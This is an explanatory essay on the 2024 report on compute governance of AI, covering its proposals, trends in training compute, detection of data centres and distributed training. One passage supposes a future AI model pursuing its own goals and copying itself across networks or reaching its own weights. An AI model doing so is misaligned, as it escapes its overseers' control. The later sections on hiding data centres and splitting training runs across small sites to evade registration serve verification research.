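# "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024): the report's argument, proposals and reception

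## The report and the background it assumes

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* is a policy report of about a hundred pages, published by nineteen authors on 14 February 2024. It concerns compute, meaning the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the hardware that supplies it. The authors argue that compute is the input to AI that governments can govern most easily. They sketch twelve ways governments might do so and describe how such measures could fail or cause harm.

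The report uses "AI governance" broadly, for all the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that shape how people research, build, deploy and use AI. Compute governance is the part that works through hardware. It can expand access to computing power as well as restrict it. For example, a government might buy computing time for university researchers or forbid the sale of chips to a rival state.

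### Authors and purpose

The citation in *CPGAI Figures* (2024), an online repository of the report's charts, lists Girish Sastry first and Lennart Heim second, and includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the economist Diane Coyle. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a University of Cambridge press release issued the day the report was published, three Cambridge institutes led the work together with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. One of the three, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also names the Montreal research institute Mila, the Harvard Kennedy School and the legal research group LawAI among the authors' employers.

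Five of the report's nineteen authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, which is a reason for caution because OpenAI trains the kind of system the report discusses. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a plain-language summary written for GovAI by Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors, raises this point and calls suspicion of bias towards AI developers "healthy". It adds that many of the mechanisms had received only cursory investigation and that, in so large a group, authorship does not mean that any author or employer endorses every statement. The report should therefore not be cited as OpenAI's position on, say, an international register of chips.

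It is unclear which way the authors' affiliations might bias the report. Duties that apply only to the largest training runs would fall on OpenAI before almost anyone else, but the report also cites critics who fear that licences for large-scale computing would keep out competitors and let the biggest firms steer their own regulator. Both effects could be real at once, so the affiliations are little help in judging any particular claim.

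The report has the modest stated aim of improving theoretical understanding of what compute governance can and cannot achieve, and encouraging more creative thinking about it. It describes many of its mechanisms as sketches of possible directions, not developed proposals. The Cambridge press release is firmer, presenting the report as a call to regulate compute and quoting Haydn Belfield, one of the lead authors, as saying that compute left ungoverned "poses severe risks to society". Six weeks later, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) restated the case on the legal and security site Lawfare, under the title *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. The GovAI summary is more cautious, noting that "some things are better ungoverned".

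"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" falls somewhere between these. It argues that governments cannot guard against the gravest risks of AI without regulating how developers build it, and that compute is probably the most practical means of regulating that work. But it does not commit to any of the twelve mechanisms.

### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip, in the authors' sense, is a high-end chip that its designers made for AI work in data centres. The definition is narrow on purpose. The Leverhulme Centre stresses that the graphics chip in a games console falls outside the report's focus, as does a small academic cluster. By the authors' estimate, AI chips made up less than 1% of all the advanced chips that factories produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips of any kind. "Advanced" here means the "7 nanometre" generation of chipmaking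 or a later one. (The figure in nanometres is now only a label for a generation, and no longer gives the size of anything on the chip.)

Engineers measure a chip's speed in operations per second, where an operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step. A chip also needs enough memory, fast access to that memory, and fast connections to other chips. No single chip can train a large model in a useful time, so developers use high-bandwidth networking to link thousands of chips into a cluster, which sits in a data centre with its own power and cooling. Most developers rent chips over the internet from a cloud provider instead of owning a data centre. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market outside China.

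Developers produce a model by training it on a very large body of data. After each portion, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. A language model usually predicts the next word of a text. One complete training process is called a training run, and the number of operations it takes is its training compute.

A footnote in the report estimates the price of training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It uses an estimate by Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that the training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The H100, the leading AI chip of the time from the American designer Nvidia, can perform at most 990 trillion operations per second at the relevant precision, and the report assumes that a real run achieves 30% of that peak. On these figures, one chip would need a little over 2,100 years to train GPT-4,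 and a cluster of 20,000 chips would need about 39 days. At the report's rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour, the training would cost roughly $100 million. Total operations, chip speed and number of chips are different quantities, but each helps determine the length or cost of a run.

After the main run, developers usually refine the model with further, much cheaper training and then deploy it. Running a finished model to get outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, is called inference. A single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, far fewer than its training did, but millions of people use these systems every day, so inference takes up most AI computing. Amazon's cloud business, for example, put it at 90% of its workload. The difference between training a model and running a single copy matters a good deal for governance. Training a frontier model (a general-purpose model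 at or near the highest capability of its time) requires a great many chips in one place, but someone who already has the weights can run a copy on a modest set of machines.

Policy writers often describe AI as the product of a triad of data, algorithms and compute. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" takes this phrase from Ben Buchanan (2020). Data are the examples from which a model learns, and algorithms are the model's design and the procedures by which it learns. Both are information, so once a paper or dataset is on the internet, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original does not withdraw the copies. Compute is physical. A chip is in one place at a time, and while one person's job occupies it, nobody else can use that capacity. The report adds talent, the skill of researchers and engineers, as a secondary input.

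### The argument

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" opens by claiming that compute matters most at the frontier. Developers have trained their most capable general-purpose models on rapidly growing amounts of compute, and the report treats the amount used as one of the better available indicators of what a system may be able to do. But a small specialised model may be both cheap to train and dangerous, and according to the report, compute governance is likely to work badly for such models.

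"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" names four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable, because large-scale AI computing takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and compare their specifications. And its supply chain is concentrated, with a few firms, sometimes only one, controlling key steps in production. The report rates each input to AI as high, medium or low on all four properties. Compute is rated high on all of them, and is the only input rated high on any. These ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. Whether data should be rated "medium" on excludability, for instance, depends on whose data they are. The ranking seems more reliable than the individual ratings, because it rests mainly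 on the difference between a physical good and information.

The report compares AI training with uranium enrichment. Uranium ore becomes a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into fuel for reactors or, at higher purity, for weapons. Raw materials likewise become chips, and training on those chips yields a model. Both processes are slow, difficult and expensive, and inspectors can in principle watch them. The report concedes that the comparison is loose. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they would nuclear material. The more serious difference is that knowing how a bomb works has often not been enough to build one, whereas anyone with a model's weights and moderate skill can skip the training. The comparison therefore supports controlling production but is much less helpful once a model has leaked.

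In most industries, regulators concentrate on harmful uses, by banning unsafe products or making manufacturers liable for damage. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" expects such rules for AI too, but gives two reasons why they would not suffice for the most severe risks and why governments should also look at inputs. First, nobody can reliably find every deployment of a model, since running a copy takes little compute and thieves may steal weights that a company never meant to release. Second, harm can be out of proportion to the scale of use. If a model helped someone design a new pathogen, one user would be enough, and the design could then spread without the model. As a precedent for regulating inputs, it cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers certain precursor chemicals as well as the weapons.

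The strength of both reasons depends largely on how dangerous one expects frontier models to become. Neither has much force for ordinary harms, such as a biased hiring tool, and "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" says that penalties after the fact often work better for these. Its case for acting early covers harms too large for anyone to make up for afterwards.

If governments do act through compute, the authors see three capacities that it can strengthen. Visibility is knowing who develops and uses advanced AI, and how. Allocation is influencing who gets AI capabilities and for what purposes. Enforcement is responding to breaches of laws and norms. The authors devised this scheme by trial and error while sorting policy ideas, and they drew on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources for visibility and enforcement. The categories overlap: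 a government that cuts off a rule-breaker's access to chips is allocating and enforcing at the same time. Under each heading the authors discuss four mechanisms. (A workload, in the table, is the computing job that a set of chips is running.)

| Visibility | Allocation | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimating actors' AI capabilities from public information about compute | Advancing beneficial AI development ahead of harmful uses | "Compute caps" through physical limits on networking between chips |
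| Required reporting of large-scale training by cloud providers and developers | Redistributing AI development and deployment within and between countries | Remote enforcement through hardware |
| An international AI chip registry | Changing the overall pace of AI progress | Multiparty control over risky training runs |
| Privacy-preserving workload monitoring | Collaboration on an AI megaproject | Digital enforcement of norms through compute providers |

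The report's twelve policy ideas differ widely in readiness. Anyone can already make estimates from public information, and governments had begun to write reporting requirements when the report appeared. By contrast, Heim and colleagues say that no chips yet existed that could form fast connections with only a limited number of others, and they call multiparty control "more speculative". The report covers what is possible for all twelve before it discusses what is desirable.

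That later discussion covers the risks. Rules on compute could expose private or commercially sensitive information, hold back economic growth and concentrate power in the hands of officials or large companies. They could also stop working as hardware and algorithms improve. The report therefore proposes five guardrails, the first of which is to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from any controls. An appendix lists eight directions for further research.

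### Compute policy in early 2024

Neither the idea nor the practice was new. The authors credit T. Hwang (2018) as an early precursor, and governments were by then already using compute as an instrument of policy in several ways:

- The United States and the European Union had each put about $50 billion of subsidies behind chip manufacturing, through laws that both called a CHIPS Act.
- The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were funding public computing facilities for AI research, partly because university researchers had fallen far behind industry in access to chips.
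- Since October 2022 the United States had used export controls to stop the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations, and it revised those rules a year later.
- Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023, required companies to notify the US government of the very largest training runs and to share the results of safety tests.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" says that it does not offer these cases as examples of wise or effective policy. The cases show only that compute governance already existed, so objections to it are objections to something governments do and not merely to a theory. The report also notes that only a handful of countries, mostly in the Global North, were involved.

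## Compute as an input to advanced AI

The case for governing compute depends on the premise that nobody can build a frontier AI model without a very large amount of it. If a small laboratory could build one with a few dozen chips, being able to count chips easily would be of little use to officials. Sastry and colleagues support the premise mainly with the history of training runs and measurements of how models improve as they grow.

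The historical figures come from Epoch. In its data on notable AI systems, training compute doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Over the same years the amount of computing that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which comes to a factor of roughly 40 to 90. Cheaper chips therefore explain very little of the growth. Developers got most of the rest by spending far more money on far larger clusters, and even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for big orders of chips. Before 2010, training compute had grown only about as fast as chips got cheaper. (A caption in the report gives the doubling time for that earlier period as 1.8 months, evidently a slip for years.)

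Epoch chose older "notable" systems by criteria such as more than 1,000 citations or an important advance on the state of the art. These criteria are hard to apply to new models, so from 2020 onwards Epoch relied on its own judgement, and the recent part of the curve depends partly on which models its staff thought important.

Spending more on compute does not prove that it improves AI. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" argues that companies keep paying for more because they keep getting results, and cites an explanation by the AI pioneer Rich Sutton. In "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay from 2019, Sutton observed that researchers kept trying to write their own knowledge of a subject, such as chess, into their programs. This helped for a while, until simpler methods that could use much more compute did better. Sutton saw this pattern across AI research since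 the 1950s.

The essay is one man's reading of the history, so I put more weight on who managed to copy GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The first groups to do so either had a lot of compute or had large grants from someone who did. They probably had good researchers too, so this evidence doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of talent. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" focuses on deep learning, which uses far more compute than some other AI techniques. Its authors concede that this biases their analysis towards finding compute important, but they defend the focus because deep learning now dominates the field.

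### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error to its size, its training data or its training compute. For language models the usual measure of error is the loss on next-word prediction. At each point in a text the model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the less probability it gave to the word that actually came next, the higher the loss. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that the relationship follows a power law:

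L = A × C⁻ᵇ

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from the data. Under a power law, multiplying C by ten cuts the loss by the same percentage whatever the starting point. If b = 0.05, for example, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, say from 2.0 to 1.78. The (geometric) average probability that the model assigns to the correct word then rises from about 13.5% to 17%. Each further 11% cut takes ten times as much compute as the last.

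Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) later found curves of a different shape, but still strong returns to scale. The curves' constants also depend on the model's design and training method, and a better algorithm gives a steeper curve. So scaling laws are evidence for the value of ideas as well as compute. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from researchers who had about as much data and compute as their predecessors. But researchers with more compute can run more experiments, which is one way to find better algorithms.

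Researchers cannot tell from a lower loss which skills a model will have. Some have found that performance on particular tasks stays near zero as models grow and then rises suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that this is partly an effect of how the tasks are scored. Suppose a task requires ten correct digits in a row, with no partial credit. A model that gets each digit right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% accuracy per digit it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. The score can therefore jump even when accuracy per digit improves smoothly. Wei (2023) answered that people often care about this kind of all-or-nothing success, and that it is hard to know beforehand which smooth measure would have predicted it.

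For a regulator, both sides' arguments lead to much the same conclusion, that compute predicts a model's general ability fairly well but is a poor guide to whether it can do a particular dangerous thing.

### The trend in 2025 and 2026

The largest training runs have kept growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year and that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) put the growth at four to five times a year and estimate that in 2023 models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for 90% of the compute used to train notable models. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the material demands of computing, gives a lower figure of 3.5 times a year, based on a line fitted to twelve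 selected models. But its end points, about 10¹⁷ operations in 2012 and an estimated 3 × 10²⁶ in 2026, imply nearly fivefold growth a year, so I wouldn't read much into the difference.

Training compute has not always risen from one leading model to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, its flagship of August 2025, with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Every previous GPT model had used more than the one before, typically about 100 times more per full generation. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for its main training run alone if OpenAI had kept to that pattern.

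Epoch AI's explanation depends on the difference between pre-training, the main run on a huge body of text, and post-training, the refinement that follows. Developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024 they found new ways to train models to reason, which made extra post-training unusually productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer who once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could presumably have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken experiments, data and time, and it was under pressure from competitors.

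In 2025, a ranking of models by training compute would have only partly matched a ranking by ability, which weakens the report's premise in one respect. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs were growing fivefold each year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat rivals.

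However, compute as a whole looks no less important. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, but it estimates from press reports of OpenAI's projections that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to media reports that Epoch AI has analysed, most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments rather than to inference or final training runs. This is hard to reconcile with the general claim that most AI compute goes to inference, at least for a company of this type, and it suggests that the size of the final run leaves out much of what a developer spends.

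It is less clear whether pre-training itself has stalled. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, thought its growth had slowed but could not tell whether it had stopped. He suggested that scaling laws may still hold while developers lack enough high-quality data to exploit them. A blogger, tmychow, tested this in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of each other, so their algorithms differ little. Their trend roughly predicted GPT-4.5's benchmark scores. This is an informal extrapolation from one company's models to another's, but it fits Epoch AI's account that scaling still worked but a cheaper method gave better results.

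Epoch AI expected total training compute to start growing again soon. Developers can't multiply post-training compute for long before it makes up most of their training compute, and after that any further increase requires a larger total. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. AI companies often do not publish these figures, so checking the forecast depends on outside estimates.

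### The limits of scaling

Sastry and colleagues list the limits of scaling among their open research questions. If past trends in spending and chip prices continued, they write, training a state-of-the-art system would cost about 2.2% of US GDP in 2032, similar to the annual cost of the Apollo programme. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that is about $660 billion for one model. Heim, one of the report's lead authors, had also warned that the hardware cost of one run could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s. He told Fortune (2024) that a run costing even 1% of GDP would need to produce very capable systems to be worth it. These projections are best read as arguments that growth in training costs must slow.

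Present costs are much smaller. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI programmes, cites estimates that 2026 training programmes cost hundreds of millions of dollars, though these come from a consultancy. A $500 million run would cost less than 0.002% of US GDP. The paper also cites Epoch AI's finding that the hardware and energy cost of the final run has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and 3.5 times a year since 2020, growth that would take it past $1 billion by 2027. From $1 billion in 2027, the slower rate gives about $80 billion in 2032, or 0.3% of a $30 trillion economy, and the faster one gives about $525 billion, or 1.8%. So the cost would come close to the 2.2% figure by then only if the pace since 2020 holds.

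TechRadar, relaying a Reuters report, puts total investment in AI since 2013 at nearly $1.6 trillion, compared with $250–300 billion in today's money for the whole Apollo programme. The AI total covers more than a decade and far more than training, so it is not directly comparable with the 2.2% figure. But it weakens the argument that investors would never commit money on an Apollo scale.

Predictions that the limit is near have a poor record so far. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's CSET argued that compute growth could not last long, partly because of cost and the limited supply of AI chips, and might already be slowing. The largest training runs kept growing. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged that private companies could pay for about a million times GPT-4's "effective" compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms.

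Construction time may limit the growth of training compute before money does. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent chips worth less than $30 million immediately and buy up to $1 billion worth in about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and one costing $10–30 billion, perhaps with its own power plant, takes two to three. If training compute is to grow fourfold a year and a data centre takes two years to build, the company must order one for runs 16 times the size of today's before it knows how today's run turned out. I find this a more convincing reason to expect a slowdown than the GDP projections, because it applies at sums companies already spend.

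Energy is a further constraint. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that if training runs kept growing 3.5-fold a year from 2026 to 2035, they would become about 80,000 times larger. If chips and data centres doubled their computing per unit of energy every two years, efficiency would improve by a factor of about 23, and energy use would still have to rise some 3,500-fold.

If growth in training compute slowed, fewer developers might abandon frontier development, leaving more of them to monitor. Each new frontier model would also stand out less, though how much less would depend on what replaced that growth.

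### Regulating development or regulating deployment

Even if compute is decisive, that alone does not mean governments should regulate it. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" justifies regulating compute by arguing that rules on deployment would not be enough for the gravest risks, because copies of a model are hard to find and some harms do not depend on how widely people use the model.

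The authors argue that penalties do least to deter the people most likely to run a stolen model, namely criminal groups and hostile states. They also consider what a regulator of deployment could realistically monitor, which might be models with access to critical infrastructure or with millions of users. This would miss a model that one person used to write a computer virus, since the virus spreads by itself. It would also miss a future model that pursued its own goals and copied itself from network to network. The authors add that such risks could arise inside an AI company before release, too early for a rule that applies only from release. The risks might be worse there if security is lax, because an internal model may be able to reach private code and even its own weights.

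Critics of this approach think the rules should apply to uses and products. They include the policy analyst Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, whom the report cites for the objections to licensing mentioned earlier. Howard argues more broadly that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer, and nobody can guarantee in advance that people will not misuse it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the point in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, so the better defences apply after the model has produced its output, in email filters for example. They would rather make society resilient to misuse than try to stop capabilities from spreading.

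I think the critics are right about fraud, and Sastry and colleagues would probably agree, since they want controls on compute only where penalties after the fact would fail. The two sides disagree about catastrophes that a single user could cause. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works there only if someone can still stop the harm at a later step. For instance, someone with the design for a pathogen still has to make it, and suppliers of genetic material can screen orders. Sastry and colleagues' approach acts early, but compute is a poor guide to what a particular model can do, and controlling it cannot recall weights that have already leaked.

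Ord qualifies the argument about copies. He notes that thresholds on training compute aim to "regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", which suits a world where most of the danger comes from training. If future models need a great deal of inference to perform well, running even a single copy of stolen weights will be expensive.

The paper's case for regulating AI development also does not establish its further conclusion that governments should do so through compute. By the paper's count, only tens of organisations work at the frontier, and a regulator could write to them. Compute becomes useful when a developer is unknown, abroad or unwilling to answer, because officials can then look for the hardware it needs.

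### Comparing the inputs

The authors' reason for choosing compute over the other inputs is a table that grades each one on the four properties described earlier. They also grade the output, a trained model:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
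| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The chapter that contains the table gives no scoring method. It does not define high, medium or low, and it explains some grades much better than others. For talent, the authors say that measures such as citation counts are unreliable and favour older researchers, and that civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may monitor people. They do not say why data should be harder to quantify than compute, although anyone can count the words in a dataset. (Quality is presumably the difficulty.)

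Without a method, nobody can reproduce the grades, add them up or measure the gap between medium and high. But compute would still rank first if every "medium" in the table were raised to "high", because it is the only input with no "low". Data, algorithms and trained models have two each, and talent has one, for quantifiability.

The paper's four properties all concern how easily a government could control an input, not how much the input matters or what burdens control would place on the public. There is some disagreement about how much compute matters. CSET, drawing partly on its survey of more than 400 AI researchers, doubts that compute is the all-purpose policy tool that many policymakers take it for.

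Compute's four high ratings in the table are also not independent. The paper says that the concentration of the supply chain makes chips easier to detect, withhold and count. If many more companies learned to make advanced AI chips, several of the ratings could fall at once.

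## Detectability of large AI data centres

Detectability, in the report's sense, is how easily people outside an organisation can notice that it is doing AI computing on a large scale. This could mean recognising a building as a data centre, learning that it holds AI chips, or learning what those chips are computing. A satellite image is often enough to find the building, but it cannot show whether the machines inside are training a language model or storing photos.

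Sastry and colleagues rate the detectability of compute as "high", but this fits data centres much better than the computing done inside them. They call AI supercomputers "highly detectable" and think most data centres are probably easy to identify in overhead images. However, they note that most data centres also do work unrelated to AI, so an official who has found one still does not know which models it hosts, if any. To find out, officials would need the owner to monitor how people use the machines, separate the AI jobs from the rest and report the result, which the paper says would raise privacy concerns.

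### Power and size

Their confidence comes from the sheer size of the machines. In a footnote they take the example of a supercomputer that Amazon's cloud business had announced, with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia sells the H100 in systems of eight chips, and each system draws 10.2 kilowatts (kW), so the cluster needs 2,500 systems:

2,500 × 10.2 kW = 25,500 kW, or 25.5 megawatts (MW)

This leaves out networking, storage and cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to how the group estimates data centre size, gives multipliers for these. Other computing equipment adds about 14%, bringing the total to 29 MW, which Epoch AI calls "IT power". For a company like Amazon, cooling and electrical losses add roughly another 20% at peak, so the whole site would need about 35 MW. Sastry and colleagues equate a few dozen megawatts with the consumption of tens of thousands of American households.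 A builder also has to obtain permits and an electricity supply on that scale, and both leave records.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" supports its claim that large data centres are rare with an estimate by Pilz and Heim (2023) that only about 140 data centres of the 100 MW class existed in 2023. The Amazon cluster needs only about a third of 100 MW, so it belongs to a much larger group. Pilz and Heim also estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres were above 10 MW, and thought this was probably an undercount. Anyone searching for a cluster like Amazon's in 2023 would have had at least several hundred candidates.

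The largest sites have since become much easier to detect. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, first in November 2026 with about 1,037 MW of IT power, some 36 times the figure for the 20,000-chip cluster. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee came second with about 946 MW. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Microsoft plans to reach about 2,263 MW at a site in Wisconsin in 2028. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. As long as developers train frontier models in ever larger buildings, those buildings will keep getting easier to find.

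### Counting data centres from outside

Epoch AI's database of AI data centres illustrates how much outsiders can learn. Epoch's staff usually begin with company announcements, news reports and social media, then look for the site in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

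Analysts look in overhead images for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Permits help to confirm what the images show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so the owner normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and power of the generators. Backup capacity has become a less reliable guide to a site's power, because the largest AI data centres increasingly install much less of it than they would need at peak.

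Epoch AI estimates power from the images by counting the cooling units and measuring their fans. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at Microsoft's Wisconsin site, Epoch AI's staff mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

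Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value would therefore usually be between about 70 and 140 MW. The group tuned its cooling model on some of the same data it used to measure the errors, so accuracy at new sites may be somewhat worse. Still, an error of this size matters little if the aim is only to judge whether a site is large enough for frontier training.

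Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the shortfall is deliberate, because the group concentrates on recent sites that will reach roughly 100 MW, most of them in the United States. Small sites could together hold a lot of capacity. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, notes that other public lists also vary in completeness and accuracy. Epoch AI could not estimate its coverage from satellite images alone and relies on separate figures for chip sales.

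Epoch AI's work on China shows that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity without the owner's help, but that the estimates are provisional. On 6 November 2026, according to its *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI cut its power estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from 184 to 170 MW, and its estimate of the site's computing capacity by about 9%. The new power figure is at most about 18% of Colossus 2's, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at only 7% of Colossus 2's, presumably because Huawei's chips do less computing per unit of power. Even a good estimate of a site's electricity supply can therefore mislead anyone who does not know which chips it uses.

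### What observers could miss

Most of this evidence comes from sites that nobody was trying to hide. Companies often announce them, and a search that starts from announcements and news does little to show whether a secret site could be found.

Small sites are difficult to find even when nobody hides them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which examines how well each detection method would work as facilities shrink, cites a program by Joshua Clymer (2025) that classifies satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. This is a single analysis with only four small sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might do better. These results also leave out false alarms, which would matter a good deal in a search of a whole country.

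The result does have a physical explanation. Cooling towers are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW, and in the United States 43% of the largest commercial buildings have them, compared with only 3% of the rest. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips fits into a fairly small building, so a row of cooling towers beside it looks odd for a building of that size. Smaller facilities can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as hospitals and supermarkets.

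A utility could search its electricity records for data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike offices. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also have this steady demand. US officials have identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The search would also need the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government could block.

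It is harder still to tell from outside whether a data centre holds AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. They suggest that infrared images could show whether a site is in use, because a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. That would not identify its chips. Very heavy cooling is a clue, since AI chips produce a lot of heat in a small space, but it is not always visible. Epoch AI reports that a standard Amazon building, with no obvious fans outside, can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips, though it expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. Where Epoch AI does not know which chips a site contains, it infers the type from records of the owner's purchases.

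Sastry and colleagues write that some data centres may be deliberately hidden underground or inside other industrial facilities, although nobody had yet shown that an AI supercomputer could be built underground. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for underground data centres with the geophysical methods that intelligence agencies already have for detecting underground construction. Other researchers have suggested that states might put data centres under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) begins from the position that it is unclear whether anyone could build them on the scale that frontier training requires, and that nobody had seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect.

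Site inspections could settle some of these doubts. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose visiting suspect sites and gathering information from the companies that supply data centres with specialised components. They also suggest that inspectors check the designs of AI data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear facilities, to ensure that there are no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

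Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hiding a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The report's example of 20,000 chips falls within that range. A site of that size would probably be easy to find if its owner did not disguise it, but officials might not find one that was disguised.

### Distributed training

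The most serious objection to detectability is that a developer might be able to split a training run over many small sites, so that there might be no large data centre to find. In ordinary training, the chips are put in one place mainly because they need very fast connections to combine their calculated changes to the model's weights after every step.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that training methods needing less communication could allow developers to use several smaller data centres, making it harder to tell which sites could contribute to a large run. They thought training over many scattered gaming chips was technically infeasible at the time. They also expected any run split between sites to still require enormous resources, which would limit who could attempt one.

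The technique has improved since. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) traces it to work by Stich (2019), in which each copy of a model trains by itself for many steps before the copies are averaged. Douillard and colleagues (2023) developed this into DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). In later versions, sites keep training while they exchange updates and can continue when some of the hardware fails.

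The largest published distributed training run, Covenant-72B, used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations and matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. This is about one-fortieth of the computation estimated for GPT-4 and less than 1/200 of that used in the largest runs in 2026. Distributed training therefore works, but no one has publicly demonstrated it anywhere near the scale of frontier models.

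Spreading a training run across several data centres would do little to hide a developer unless the sites were too small to stand out. Sevilla and Troynikov (2025) considered a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites, which would let a developer get round the limits of local power grids. Each site would need about 435 MW, so observers could find all of them, though they might not realise that the sites were working together.

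Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, concludes that a determined developer could train models above existing and proposed compute thresholds by spreading the hardware across sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, though less efficiently than in one data centre.

This conclusion comes from a simulation that Rahman fitted to experiments far smaller than a frontier run. The results for the largest runs are especially uncertain because they extrapolate far beyond those experiments. Some assumptions also favour the evader, such as plentiful fresh training data. Rahman thinks the extra cost is unattractive to developers at present, but that regulation could give some of them a reason to pay it.

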